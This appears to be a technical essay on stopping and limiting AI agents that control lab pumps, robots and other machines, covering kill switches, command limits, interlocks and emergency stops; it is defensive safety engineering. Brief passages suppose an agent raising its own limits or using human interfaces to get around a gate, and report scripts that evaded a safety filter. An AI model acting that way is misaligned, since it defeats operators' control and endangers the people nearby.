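Suppose a planner decides to restart the conveyor, and the command waits for confirmation. If someone stops the conveyor five seconds later, the command fails its last check even though it passed an earlier one.

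To test this, D'Agati and colleagues held a restart command at the gate for 40 milliseconds and sent a stop between 0 and 60 milliseconds after the command. They ran 330 trials with the ordinary check and 330 with the stricter one. Without the fence, XAIR released the restart after the stop in 238 trials with the ordinary check and 245 with the stricter one. With the fence, this never happened, and all the valid commands in the control trials still went through.

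The fence needs the gate's halt list to work as a kill switch. The fence refuses decisions made before the stop, but an agent can restart the machine with a new decision one second later, so the halt list has to block new commands. The fence also relies on clocks. If the planner's clock runs a minute fast, a command from just before the stop appears newer than the stop. Lease numbers avoid this problem, so they are the better choice where the gate already uses them.

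The fence also does not help if the stop arrives after the command has been released. From then on, only the machine or the software directly in front of it can prevent the command from taking effect.

### Where one laboratory drew the line

The chromatography laboratory of Liu and colleagues provides a practical example of a commit point. Their agent compared six oxidizing mixtures, each at four strengths, for making an organic dye. It chose the order of measurements on a plate of 28 samples and controls, interpreted the results and ranked the mixtures. A separate analysis of the same data supported the ranking.

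Nine of the 12 automatic refusals came from checks in the agent program. The other three came from the service on the instrument's own computer, twice because another session had claimed the instrument and once because the queue was full. The service keeps the claims and the queue, which can change at any moment, so an earlier check could have read only a copy. This fits the principle of D'Agati and colleagues.

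Besides the emergency stop, a researcher has two milder controls. One switches off the agent's permission to execute, which takes effect before its next action that would change anything. The other is a "Stop" button that cancels whatever the agent is currently doing. None of the three stops a running injection, so the commit point is the moment the instrument takes control of the injection.

The service on the instrument's computer also has an abort control, so the laboratory apparently chose this point. Each run takes seven minutes and normally uses 0.2 microlitres of a sample that someone has already prepared, so aborting it would lose data without making anyone safer. The choice would be harder to defend if the agent also mixed the chemicals, as Liu and colleagues plan for it to do next.

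The queue holds up to 20 runs. If a similar system refused only new submissions, a full queue would keep the instrument running for another 2 hours and 20 minutes, so the switch should usually empty the queue too.

The physical campaign tested the gate's refusals, but Liu and colleagues report that nobody used the emergency stop or the "Stop" button while the instrument was running. The study is therefore good evidence that the gate can refuse commands, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone triggers a stop.

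### Marking the commit point of each command

A command beyond the gate can be in one of four states. It is queued while a program outside the device holds it, and buffered once the device has accepted it but not begun. After that it is executing, and then done. The following procedure finds the commit point for one type of command:

1. Follow the command from the gate to the moving part and list every place where it can wait, including drivers and cable adapters with their own memory.
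2. For each place, find the message that removes a waiting command. If there is none, the command cannot be withdrawn once it enters that place.
3. Measure the slowest removal. A press is certain to work only if it comes at least that long before the command moves on.
4. Choose a reading that shows whether the removal worked and that the agent cannot alter.
5. If the reading is missing, assume that the command has reached the next state.
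6. Record the result in the gate's list of commands, and repeat the measurement whenever someone changes the device's software.

For the syringe pump, the procedure might give this result:

| State | Where the dispense is | What removes or ends it | Evidence | What nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queued | Service on the laboratory's computer | Deleting the job | The service confirms the removal | Nothing |
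| Buffered | Pump controller's memory | A "stop and clear" command, if the pump has one | The pump is idle and the scale has not moved | Nothing |
| Executing | Motor and plunger | A stop command or the emergency stop | The scale is steady | The liquid already delivered |
| Done | Vessel | Nothing | The scale shows the full amount | All 20 mL |

Suppose the gate passes a dispense command while the pump is finishing a rinse that goes to waste. The command waits in the queue for 4 seconds and in the controller for another 0.1 seconds before the motor starts. If deleting a job can take up to 0.3 seconds, pressing the kill switch within the first 3.7 seconds is certain to withdraw the command.

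A press at 3.8 seconds may fail in an unexpected way. The "stop and clear" command could reach the pump at 3.9 seconds, when its memory is still empty, and the deletion could reach the queue at 4.05 seconds, when the job has already left. The dispense slips between the two and starts on a pump that the switch has just stopped. The switch should therefore send the stop again after the queue has answered:

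```
recall(dispense):
    send "stop and clear" to the pump
    ask the queue to delete the job, and wait at most 0.5 seconds
    if the queue answers "deleted":          return "withdrawn"
    send "stop and clear" to the pump again
    if the queue gave no answer, or the pump is not idle,
       or the scale is unsteady or unreadable:

return "unknown"
    if the scale never moved:                return "withdrawn"
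    return "cut short or finished", with the volume from the scale
```

The procedure sends the queue a delete request without first checking whether the job is there, because the job could leave between the check and the deletion. The queue's response is conclusive, because the queue itself determines whether the request arrived in time.

The log should also include the "unknown" result. XAIR keeps separate records for commands it has authorized, commands it has released and commands whose effects the machine has confirmed. A released command stays under "unknown effect" until a report arrives. A log that recorded every released dispense as completed, or every cancelled one as prevented, would mislead the person who has to decide what to do with the vessel.

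Other commands on the same bench reach the point of no recall at different times. A command to open a valve between two vessels cannot be recalled almost as soon as the valve opens, because the liquids begin to mix. A heater command allows more time, since restoring the old setting within a second leaves the vessel's temperature nearly unchanged. An emailed order for chemicals cannot be recalled once the mail server accepts it, long before anything arrives. The gate should hold the valve command and the email longest, because pressing the kill switch soon after their release achieves the least.

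Dispensing a liquid becomes irreversible one drop at a time, so pressing the kill switch halfway through can still keep the remaining liquid in the syringe if the pump responds to a stop command.

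## Limiting what the last command can do

A stop command can arrive too late, and some devices do not have one. In either case, a command the gate has already released will run to completion, and the only limit on the harm is how much that command makes the device do. Before the agent starts work, a laboratory can restrict how much any single command can do, without knowing which command will be a mistake.

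### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | What it restricts | Example on the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude limit | The size of a commanded quantity | At most 2 mL per dispense and 10 mL per minute |
| Rate-of-change limit | How quickly a quantity may change | The heater's set temperature rises by at most 2 °C per minute |
| Duration limit | How long one command may run | No dispense lasts more than 12 seconds |
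| Dose limit | The total over many commands | At most 20 mL into one vessel per experiment |
| Queue limit | How many commands may wait beyond the gate | At most one |
| Command expiry | How long a command runs without renewal | The pump stops 3 seconds after the last renewal |

Limits on speed are the easiest to misjudge, because a lower speed reduces the residual effect only if something ends the action early. If the laboratory halves the pump's top speed to 5 mL per minute to make mistakes less serious, a 20 mL command still delivers 20 mL unless something stops the pump. When a technician presses the switch after 10 seconds, 19.2 mL is still to be delivered, compared with 18.3 mL at the old speed. A ceiling on the volume of each command works even if every later protection fails.

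### The most that can happen after a press

In any stretch of time, the pump delivers at most its top flow rate multiplied by the length of that stretch. After someone presses the switch, the stretch ends when the device stops or the command finishes, whichever comes first. Commands already waiting beyond the gate may still run, and the machine may release energy it has stored. The residual effect therefore has an upper bound:

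```
residual effect ≤ rate limit × time until the device stops or the command ends
                + everything in the queued commands
                + the effect of stored energy
```

In the pump, the stored energy is mostly pressure in the tubing, which can push out a few more drops after the plunger halts. In a robot arm it is momentum, and in a hot plate it is heat. The simplest way to measure this term for the pump is to stop it at full speed several times and note how much the scale reading rises after each stop.

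The table applies the bound to the pump, leaving out those last drops and assuming that the gate refuses all new commands from the moment someone presses the kill switch.

| Protection | Still flows if pressed 10 seconds into a command | Still flows at the worst moment |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a 20 mL command | 18.3 mL | 20 mL |
| Ceiling of 2 mL per command | 0.33 mL | 2 mL |
| The same ceiling, with one more command queued | 2.33 mL | 4 mL |
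| The same ceiling and queue, with a device stop after 1 second that leaves the queue intact | 2.17 mL | 2.17 mL |
| The same, but the stop also clears the queue | 0.17 mL | 0.17 mL |

An agent adding 20 mL under this ceiling has to send ten commands, and the gate can block any of them. In the original example, the technician noticed the wrong volume after 30 seconds, when the pump had delivered 5 mL. With the ceiling and no queue, the pump would have been halfway through the third command, with 1 mL left to deliver. The vessel would have received 6 mL instead of 20 mL, even if the pump had no stop command.

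A device stop that works within one second limits the residual effect more than the ceiling does, to 0.17 mL even for the 20 mL command. But its signal has to cross a network and reach a working controller. If the stop fails, 18.3 mL flows without the ceiling and 0.33 mL with it. The builder should therefore choose the ceiling as if there were no device stop.

The limit on each command can also be calculated from the harm it must prevent. If the vessel can safely take 3 mL more than planned and one command may be waiting behind the one running, each command should deliver at most 1.5 mL. With no queue, each could deliver up to 3 mL.

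Some laboratories already prevent commands from queuing. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that studies tiny magnetic sensors in diamond. A fixed program checks that every number in a request is within its permitted range, and refuses the request if another job is queued or running. The agent can analyse data while it waits. The flow-chemistry robot in *La Agente Óptima* has a looser rule. It admits one campaign at a time, but a campaign is a series of experiments, so the rule does little to limit how much work may be waiting.

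### Letting silence end the action

Command expiry ends a command after a set time unless it is renewed. Suppose the pump needs a renewal every 3 seconds and the agent's software sends one through the gate every second. When the technician presses the switch, the gate blocks further renewals, and the pump stops 2 to 3 seconds later. In that time, at most 0.5 mL flows, whatever volume the agent requested.

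When a command expires, the pump stops without needing a message, so expiry works even if someone unplugs the network cable or the agent's computer crashes. A stop command would not get through in those cases, and the expiry of a lease would not halt the motor.

The countdown has to run in the pump's own controller. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running many kinds of robot, in which a supervisor program watches for heartbeat messages while a task runs. The supervisor can detect when the heartbeats stop, but its stop command must then reach the robot. A countdown in the controller does not need that command. The design also includes limits local to each robot, and a countdown would belong among them.

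Expiry fails if the wrong component sends the renewals. A pump driver might renew the command automatically so that programmers don't have to. The driver would then keep the pump running after the gate had blocked the agent, like the worker threads that continue after a cancel. Each renewal should come from the program that requested the liquid and should pass through the gate. A separate limit on total duration is also necessary, because otherwise an agent could keep renewing the command until the syringe is empty.

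What happens on expiry depends on the device. A syringe pump should halt, but a cooling circuit should probably keep cooling, and a stirrer in a reacting mixture should keep stirring. Devices that keep running should return to a setting that a person chose in advance. The length of the countdown is a compromise. A 3-second countdown allows for one lost renewal, but a half-second countdown could interrupt the experiment whenever the network is briefly busy.

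### Where a limit belongs

A limit near the motor covers more commands than one near the model. Firmware, the permanent program inside a device, receives commands from the agent, a technician's laptop and the manufacturer's phone app, so a limit there applies to all three. The gate covers only the agent's commands, but it can keep totals and identify which experiment is running.

| Place | What it suits | What can defeat it |
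|---|---|---|
| The hardware itself | An absolute maximum, such as the amount of liquid loaded | Someone fitting a different part |
| Firmware | Top speed, largest command, command expiry | A wrong setting in the device |
| Control system | Limits that several programs share, and forbidden combinations | A front panel or second cable |
| Gate | Dose, queue length, limits for one experiment | Any path around the gate |
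| Prompt | Telling the agent what the gate will refuse | A mistake by the model |

A hardware limit can be very cheap. If the vessel can take only 6 mL, the technician can fill the syringe with just 6 mL, so that no software fault can deliver 20 mL. This works as long as the pump cannot refill the syringe from a bottle.

The most detailed advice on where to put limits comes from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, from September 2026, recommends treating an agent as a fallible operator and never as a safety controller. It also recommends building limits on travel, speed, acceleration, exposure and command rate, and bans on dangerous combinations of settings, into the firmware or control system wherever possible, and otherwise into the fixed code of the tools the agent calls. A request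 outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware.

Prompts don't count as limits because a model may misunderstand an instruction or apply it in the wrong place. In the diamond-sensor laboratory, the agent's file of standing guidance included an instruction not to treat a successful curve fit as proof that a signal was present. According to Isogawa and colleagues, the agent applied this instruction too broadly and also stopped using the fit to find the signal's frequency. It took the lowest measured point instead, which could leave an error in the measurements that followed. A prompt such as "never add more than 2 mL" could fail in the same way, for example if the agent took it to mean 2 mL per minute.

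Telling the agent its limits is still useful, because it can then plan ten small dispenses instead of requesting one large one that the gate will refuse. But the gate should enforce the limits whether or not the agent has read them.

A control system's limits apply only to commands that pass through it. The Photon Source's measurement software allows only one action that changes the equipment at a time, so it blocks an agent from moving a motor during a scan. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents* points out that the software cannot detect an operator moving the same motor by hand, or a second program moving it through its own connection. On the facility's particle accelerator, a gate checks each change against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each channel.

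The builder must also decide what happens to a command that exceeds a limit. The gate can refuse the command or clamp it, which means reducing it to the largest permitted value. Clamping suits a robot that receives many small speed commands every second, because refusing one might make the arm jerk. PhyAgentOS, for example, clamps the output of its robot-control models. Refusal is better for the pump. If the gate reduced 20 mL to 2 mL without notifying the agent, the agent would record 20 mL and base its next decision on liquid that never reached the vessel.

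### Robots that work beside people

For a robot arm, the limit is usually on speed or force. When someone presses the switch, the arm still has momentum and may be moving towards a colleague's hand because of its last command. The main international standard is ISO 10218, whose second part covers robot workplaces. BSI's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) lists the edition of 5 February 2025 as current.

The previous edition, from 2011, named force limiting as a way to protect people but gave few details. A separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied the first limits in 2016, and the 2025 edition incorporated it. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions. The 2025 edition sets limits for 29 regions of the body. The table of values is formally guidance, but the binding text refers to it and requires whoever installs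 the robot to measure the forces and pressures of contact.

The limits are different for a clamped body part, which cannot get away from the robot, than for one that the robot only knocks aside. They restrict both force and pressure. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for large contact areas such as a padded arm.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the contact limits largely to a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. The permitted force is at least twice as high for a contact shorter than half a second as for sustained pressing.

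A robot's controller cannot simply command a gentle collision, because the force depends on how fast the arm is already moving. Zanella and colleagues show how to turn a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent soft tissue. When the robot hits at speed v, the spring compresses until both masses move together. At that moment, the tissue has absorbed the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost:

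```
μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

energy absorbed:             ½ μ v²
energy at force F:           F² / (2k)
highest permitted speed:     v_max = F_max / √(μ k)
```

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 6 kg hits a forearm of 2 kg, the specification's value. With a stiffness of 60,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 150 newtons, both round numbers chosen for illustration, μ is 1.5 kg and the highest permitted speed is 0.5 metres per second. If a table behind the forearm keeps it from moving away, μ rises to the robot's full 6 kg and the highest permitted speed falls to 0.25 metres per second.

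Like the 2 mL ceiling on the pump, the speed limit on the arm reduces the harm done if the stop fails. The robot still hits someone, but the force should remain near the level at which pain begins. The standard also defines a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. An arm moving at that speed that takes 0.4 seconds to stop travels at most 100 millimetres after the press.

These numbers apply to a particular robot doing a particular job. If pressure is the limiting factor, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed, so an arm that is safe with a padded gripper may be unsafe with a glass pipette. For this reason, as Zanella and colleagues note, the 2025 edition applies the term "collaborative" only to whole applications and no longer to robots themselves. Laboratories should also check the standard's scope, because it excludes loads such as acids and bases (ISO, 2025),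 which even a gentle collision can spill.

### How limits fail

**Small actions add up.** A pump with a 2 mL ceiling can still deliver 600 mL in an hour if the agent keeps sending commands and the pump can refill. The gate therefore needs a dose limit as well:

```
dispense(vessel, volume):
    if volume > 2 mL:                                 refuse
    if a command is already waiting at the pump:      refuse
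    if total[vessel] + volume > dose_limit[vessel]:   refuse
    total[vessel] = total[vessel] + volume            (save to disk)
    release
```

Like the gate's other checks, this procedure must handle only one request at a time. The gate keeps one total per vessel, not per agent, because two agents could otherwise each add a full dose. It adds the volume to that total before it releases the command, so a dispense with an unknown outcome counts as delivered. Only a person should reset the total, after replacing the vessel.

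A dose limit helps only if someone sets it for the specific experiment. A general limit of 20 mL would have allowed the technician's wrong volume.

Commands that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Adding 2 mL of a solvent may be safe, and so may heating the vessel to 90 °C, but adding the solvent to a vessel already at 90 °C could make the solvent boil over. A safety check that looks at each value separately would allow both commands.

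In physical experiments, settings that are each within their safe range can often be dangerous in combination. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that measures graphene devices at very low temperatures. Each device's datasheet gives a safe range for each of two control voltages. The electric field across the graphene depends on the difference between their effects, so it is strongest when one voltage is at the top of its range and the other is at the bottom. If that combination were dangerous, checking each voltage against its own range would not prevent it. The control system or an interlock on the machine should therefore check both voltages together.

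An agent with access to the settings might raise a limit that blocks its task, or a hurried engineer might raise one and forget to restore it. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot standard requires safety settings to be protected against unauthorized changes, including with a checksum, a short number computed from all the settings that almost certainly changes if any of them does. At every start, the gate can likewise compute a checksum of its limits and operate only if it matches one stored on another computer.

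HERA and the diamond-sensor laboratory handle this risk differently. HERA's operator runs code that applies the datasheet's limits and raises an error before any hardware moves if a setting is outside them. The agent is not supposed to change the limits, but it works on the computer that controls the instruments and has broad access to it. The rule therefore probably depends partly on the agent obeying it. In the diamond-sensor laboratory, Isogawa and colleagues keep the agent on a separate computer with no access to the instrument drivers. It may read the control code, but a person must approve any change.

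The same numerical limit can also allow a different physical amount if the hardware changes. A syringe pump calculates volume from the distance the plunger moves and the diameter of the syringe. If a technician fits a syringe twice as wide and forgets to enter the new diameter, a command for 2 mL delivers 8 mL. Neither the gate nor a checksum would detect the error, but the scale under the vessel would show it after the first dispense.

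**Harm begins inside the permitted range.** In the best recent example, from a HERA session in August 2026, the agent was checking a new device when it found that a leakage current was rising faster than in proportion to the voltage. This current passes through insulation that should block it, and a sharp rise can be an early sign that the insulation is failing. Every voltage was within the datasheet limits, so the range check allowed them all.

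The agent stopped by itself, notified the operator and waited 11.4 hours for an answer. The operator judged the leakage acceptable and let the work continue. The case shows that a range written in advance can miss a warning sign that appears only in the measurements, but it doesn't show that permitted voltages damaged the device.

The agent's caution was useful, but a laboratory should not depend on it, because another agent might have carried on. A safer design would also limit the response by cutting the voltage whenever the leakage current exceeds a set value. For the pump, the gate could block the next 2 mL dose if the last one raised the vessel's temperature by more than a few degrees.

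### The price of tight limits

Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot could trivially satisfy the safety standards if its owner kept it switched off. Every tighter limit also reduces what the robot can do, so the builder needs to know by how much.

Dividing the pump's 20 mL into ten commands with half-second pauses adds only about 4.5 seconds to a 120-second dispense. The pauses matter only if the chemistry needs a steady flow. A ceiling of 0.1 mL per command would require 200 commands, and the pauses would nearly double the time. If a person had to approve each command, even ten would be too many, and people would soon approve them without looking. It is better to have a person approve the whole series once and have the gate release it in small steps.

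When contact force is limited, a robot's permitted speed depends on its effective mass, which is usually estimated as half its moving mass plus its load. Experiments cited by Zanella and colleagues found that this estimate is often too high, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be. In some positions it is too low, and the permitted speed may be unsafe. Calculating the effective mass more accurately for each position would make the robot faster and safer, but it requires an accurate model of the arm. Where a job needs high speed, Hartmann and colleagues expect that keeping people at a distance, or slowing the robot as they approach, will often be better than limiting the force of contact.

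In research, tight limits can prevent a discovery. HERA also searched a graphene device for superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance. In one session, the agent did not search close enough to the edge of the permitted voltages and concluded that the device was not superconducting. After a message from the operator, it searched further and found the effect near that edge. Slightly tighter limits might have prevented the discovery without anyone realizing it.

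One solution is to set two limits. Below the lower one, the agent works freely, and between the two it must ask a person. Above the higher one, the equipment rejects commands from anyone until the limit is changed through a formal review. HERA's instructions similarly separate operations that need the operator's consent from operations that are banned. In one session, the agent asked for consent to change an amplifier's settings. Getting consent can be slow, as the 11.4-hour wait showed, so the lower limit should be high enough that routine work rarely reaches it.

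An agent that only reads data can be valuable and needs none of these limits on its commands. Most of the agent work on the Photon Source's accelerator is of this kind. One agent searched two years of records for the beam monitors that failed most often, so that staff could repair the worst ones. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents* reports that agents there may change the machine only during well-defined measurements, using existing routines. A laboratory can start the same way and give the agent control of the pump later, beginning with a volume at which a mistake would be tolerable.

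## Interlocks and stops on the machine itself

A ceiling of 2 mL per command applies equally to a vessel at room temperature and one about to boil. To make the pump's behaviour depend on the vessel's temperature, the laboratory needs an interlock, which consists of a sensor, a condition and a part that blocks the actuator. In a simple version, the pump motor gets its power through a temperature switch on the vessel, and the switch opens above 60 °C. Above that temperature, the motor has no power, whatever command its controller has received.

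Some interlocks only prevent an action from starting, while others also stop one that has begun. NASA's *Hazardous Commands*, a handbook page on commands that could cause serious accidents, recommends letting a running automated sequence finish before a software inhibit takes effect, unless the sequence contributes to the hazard. If the pump's interlock checked the temperature only at the start, the pump would keep dispensing even if the vessel then overheated.

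Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a machine with an interlocked guard, such as a hinged cover, must not start until the guard is closed, and opening the guard must trigger a stop. If someone could reach the moving parts before they stop, the guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed. A locking cover over the syringe would protect a colleague who reads "available" on the screen and tries to reach in while the motor is still pushing.

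### Wired and programmed interlocks

A wired interlock puts its switches one after another in the same circuit:

```
the motor has power only while:
    the temperature switch is closed
    and the cover switch is closed
    and the emergency-stop switch is closed
```

Any open switch cuts the power, and so does a broken wire or a loose plug. The Machinery Regulation requires interlocked guards to fail this way, so that the machine stops or cannot start if a component fails or is missing. A switch whose contacts have welded together fails the opposite way, staying closed when it should open. Designers therefore often use two switches and compare their states.

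In a programmed interlock, a controller reads the sensors and runs a program that allows or blocks the action. This makes it easier to combine readings, such as the two graphene voltages that are dangerous only together, and to record which condition blocked an action. But a fault in the program can disable the interlock, and so can anyone who can change the program.

Programmed interlocks vary widely in quality. Safety controllers are self-checking computers built to published reliability standards. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens design in which a safety controller reads an emergency-stop button and cuts a machine's power. The design's calculated rate of dangerous failure is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 15,000 years of operation. An ordinary control program on a desktop computer has no such figure.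 A laboratory should use wiring or a safety controller for the few interlocks that protect people, and ordinary software for those that protect only samples.

### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing hardware interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found that the manufacturer decided not to duplicate all of these in the new machine and relied more on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses that caused deaths and serious injuries.

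The manufacturer's safety analysis had left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose in early 1986, the company replied that an overdose was impossible. Two more patients received overdoses in Tyler, Texas, that spring before anyone found the software fault.

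Leveson and Turner warn against blaming an accident on a single cause, but the Therac-20 is a useful comparison with the Therac-25. Its software had related faults, but its hardware interlocks prevented any injuries, and nobody recognized the faults until after the Therac-25 accidents. A working interlock can therefore hide the fault it catches, so a laboratory should log every time an interlock blocks an action and investigate any it did not expect.

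Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces standard hardware backups and interlocks, and often controls the hardware backups that remain. A relay in front of the pump is one of these software-controlled backups if the agent's computer decides when the relay opens.

### One rule for the agent and the panel

An interlock should apply to every command, whether it comes from the agent or from a person at the control panel. A technician in a hurry can also heat the wrong vessel, and an agent may find a way to send commands through an interface meant for people. Overriding an interlock for maintenance should require a physical key, and the gate should block the agent while the override is active.

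The sputtering machine in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, from September 2026, follows this rule. It coats a mirror by knocking atoms off a block of material so that they settle on the mirror. The vacuum system has stronger protection because a separate controller runs it. The workstation can read the state of the vacuum but cannot send commands to the vacuum system, so an agent working through the workstation cannot either.

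The agent does not always find out when the machine's interlocks refuse a command. The control software reports success as soon as it accepts a request, and a later refusal appears only in the event log. In one case, the software accepted a command in the wrong format and discarded it without logging anything, so a power supply stayed off although the caller had received no error. NASA's handbook recommends that software reject an unsafe command and alert whoever is in charge. If a machine doesn't do this, the gate should read the device's state after each command.

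One coating run finished normally on an empty holder, wasting a few hours, because no sensor checked whether there was anything to coat. A pump with no vessel under it would pour its contents onto the bench, which a simple switch under the vessel could prevent. Several of the coating machine's other rules, including how fast the power may rise and how long a run may last, exist only in written instructions that the operator applies.

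The paper acknowledges that nobody has deliberately attacked the machine's protections and that its lead author owns the company that sells the control software. It shows how the protections are built and how they behaved over a few runs, but not whether they would withstand an agent trying to get around them.

The trapped-ion platform in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, from June 2026, goes further and withholds its most hazardous hardware from the agent. It does this in two ways:

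- **Refusal by the filter.** A doser lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber through a high-voltage valve. The filter simulates each script before it runs, and rejects any script that would operate the doser.
- **No connection.** An oven supplies the atoms for the trap. It runs from a bench power supply on a separate cable, and the agent has no interface to it.

Leaving a device unconnected is safer than relying on the filter, and it is the simplest protection when the agent never needs that device. The researchers attacked their own filter with 1,932 scripts and found that some could evade its check of the code. The simulation can also miss an instruction that reaches a device at a lower level than it models. Gaps like these could expose the doser but not the oven, unless the oven's cable runs to a computer that the agent's scripts can reach.

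### Three ways to stop a machine

Interlocks act only on the conditions someone specified, so a machine also needs a way to stop for any other reason. IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, defines three stop categories. The *Stop Categories* page of Universal Robots' manual describes them for a robot arm.

| Category | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | The machine coming to rest safely without power |
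| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | A working controller until the machine is at rest |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power and keeps its power | A working controller and power supply during and after the stop |

Category 0 depends on the least equipment, but it doesn't always stop a machine fastest. A motor without power can't brake, so a heavy arm without mechanical brakes may coast further than it would under category 1. Category 2 leaves the machine ready to continue, but a fault in the controller could start it moving again. Under the standard, an emergency stop is normally category 0 or 1.

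### When cutting the power is dangerous

The most common reason not to cut the power is that something would fall. Leuze, which makes safety sensors, warns that a vertical axis without a brake can drop after someone shuts off its compressed air. A gripper that needs power to stay closed would drop a flask of acid if the power were cut. The Machinery Regulation requires that a machine not drop a piece it is holding, and it allows some circuits to stay live to hold parts, provided the operator remains protected. A mechanical solution is usually better. For example, a gripper that closes by spring and opens by motor will hold the flask through a power cut.

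Some commands put only the experiment at risk. On the trapped-ion platform, switching off the field that holds the ions releases all of them, and the laboratory then has to reload the trap, so the platform's operators approve that command themselves.

A walking robot is the hardest machine to stop safely. Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied a two-legged Unitree G1 that carried small cubes beside a conveyor. The robot falls over without power, so its safe state is a balanced stand, which requires working motors, sensors and balancing software. Stopping it too hard can also make it fall, and if the stop arrives mid-step, the robot generally has to finish the step first.

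The balancing robot's safety system used certified parts up to and including the safety controller. From there, the stop command travelled by radio to an onboard computer with no safety rating, and then to the manufacturer's balancing software. In the Siemens design, the two switches that cut power have a calculated dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, but nobody has calculated a rate for the balancing robot.

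The team interrupted communication with the robot in 12 trials, and each time the robot reached a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a 28% chance of staying upright in all 12 trials. The Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if a validation signal does not arrive in time, which is a form of command expiry.

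Stopping time also determines how far away people must stay. The robot's cell has a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone crosses it. The standard formula for placing one is:

```
minimum distance = approach speed × total stopping time + allowance for reach
```

The formula assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case stopping time of about 1.1 seconds, so the distance is at least 1.76 metres before the allowance. The whole cell measures only about 3 by 1.5 metres, and the robot may be walking towards the curtain. The team therefore limits where the robot may walk and how fast.

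### Stopping the agent without dropping the patient

Ending an agent's authority and stopping its machine should be separate actions, because cutting the power can cause harm. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) give the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Stopping the robot halfway could cause the injury the stop was meant to prevent.

Eide and Holt propose that the robot lose its full authority at once but keep operating under tight restrictions. It slows down, brings the patient to a supported position and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody takes over in time, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop. An immediate power cut remains available for emergencies such as a collision. Eide and Holt give no test results for the proposal and do not specify how long each step may take.

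If an AI agent has been controlling the robot, a simple program that can only lower the patient and hold still should take over for those last movements. Otherwise the sequence depends on the component that someone has just decided to stop. The gate should already be refusing the agent's commands by then. The same approach would suit a robot arm that carries open flasks.

### Why the emergency stop needs its own path

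An emergency stop should act directly on the machine's power or on the safety input of its motor drive. The 1996 edition of ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, required the stop function to override all others in every operating mode (ISO, 1996). That edition is no longer current, but IDEC's *ISO13850*, a manufacturer's summary of the standard, describes the same priority.

Sending the emergency stop through the agent's gate would undermine this priority. The gate must refuse commands when it loses contact with its switch, and a badly written rule could make it refuse the stop as well. The gate may also be restarting or waiting for a disk when someone presses the button. Anyone who took control of the gate could also block the stop.

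Stopping a machine through ordinary software can be slow. The coating machine's abort command starts an orderly shutdown that takes about 30 seconds, but the command reports success long before the machine is safe. If a recipe has opened a dialog box on the operator's screen, the shutdown can stall until someone closes it. This procedure is reasonable for ending a coating run but unsuitable for an emergency such as a trapped hand.

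The emergency stop should still signal the gate to block the agent, so that the agent doesn't keep sending commands to a machine without power. A second contact in the button can send this signal. Information should pass only from the button to the gate, and the gate should have no way to release the button. According to Leuze, only a deliberate action by a person may reset an emergency stop. On the walking robot, the stop stays in force until the operator clears its cause and acknowledges it on a screen.

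The emergency stop cannot replace interlocks or guards, because it works only if someone notices the danger and presses the button. IDEC describes it as a complementary measure for this reason.

### An excavator that loses permission halfway

A planned stop can reduce harm that neither a gate nor a power cut handles well. Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues simulated a 30-tonne excavator that works from a language model's plans in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026). In the main test, the excavator had approval to dump soil at a site, and the operator closed the site after the movement had begun.

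Each movement needs an approval called a lease, which works only once, unlike the renewable leases on devices. The lease covers the exact motion, the starting position and the operator's current rules, so nobody can substitute another motion, even one that would be acceptable on its own. The gate checks the lease again just before the movement starts, and a lock prevents a revocation between that check and the start. In testing, none of the 552 attacks produced an unauthorized movement, and the gate accepted all 120 legitimate requests.

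The gate allows the starting position to differ by up to about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees, in each joint, because the machine shifts slightly while it waits. A gate that required an exact match would have refused all 52 delayed movements in the tests.

Once the excavator is moving, a monitor checks every 10 milliseconds whether the approval is still valid. The researchers closed the site at ten different moments in each of four digging conditions. Without the monitor, the excavator carried on and put up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil into the closed site. With the monitor, no soil reached the site if the closure came before dumping began. If it came during dumping, the result depended on how the machine stopped.

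| Response to the closure | Most soil in the closed site | Peak swing torque, share of nominal limit | Back-swing | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 m³ | – | – | – |
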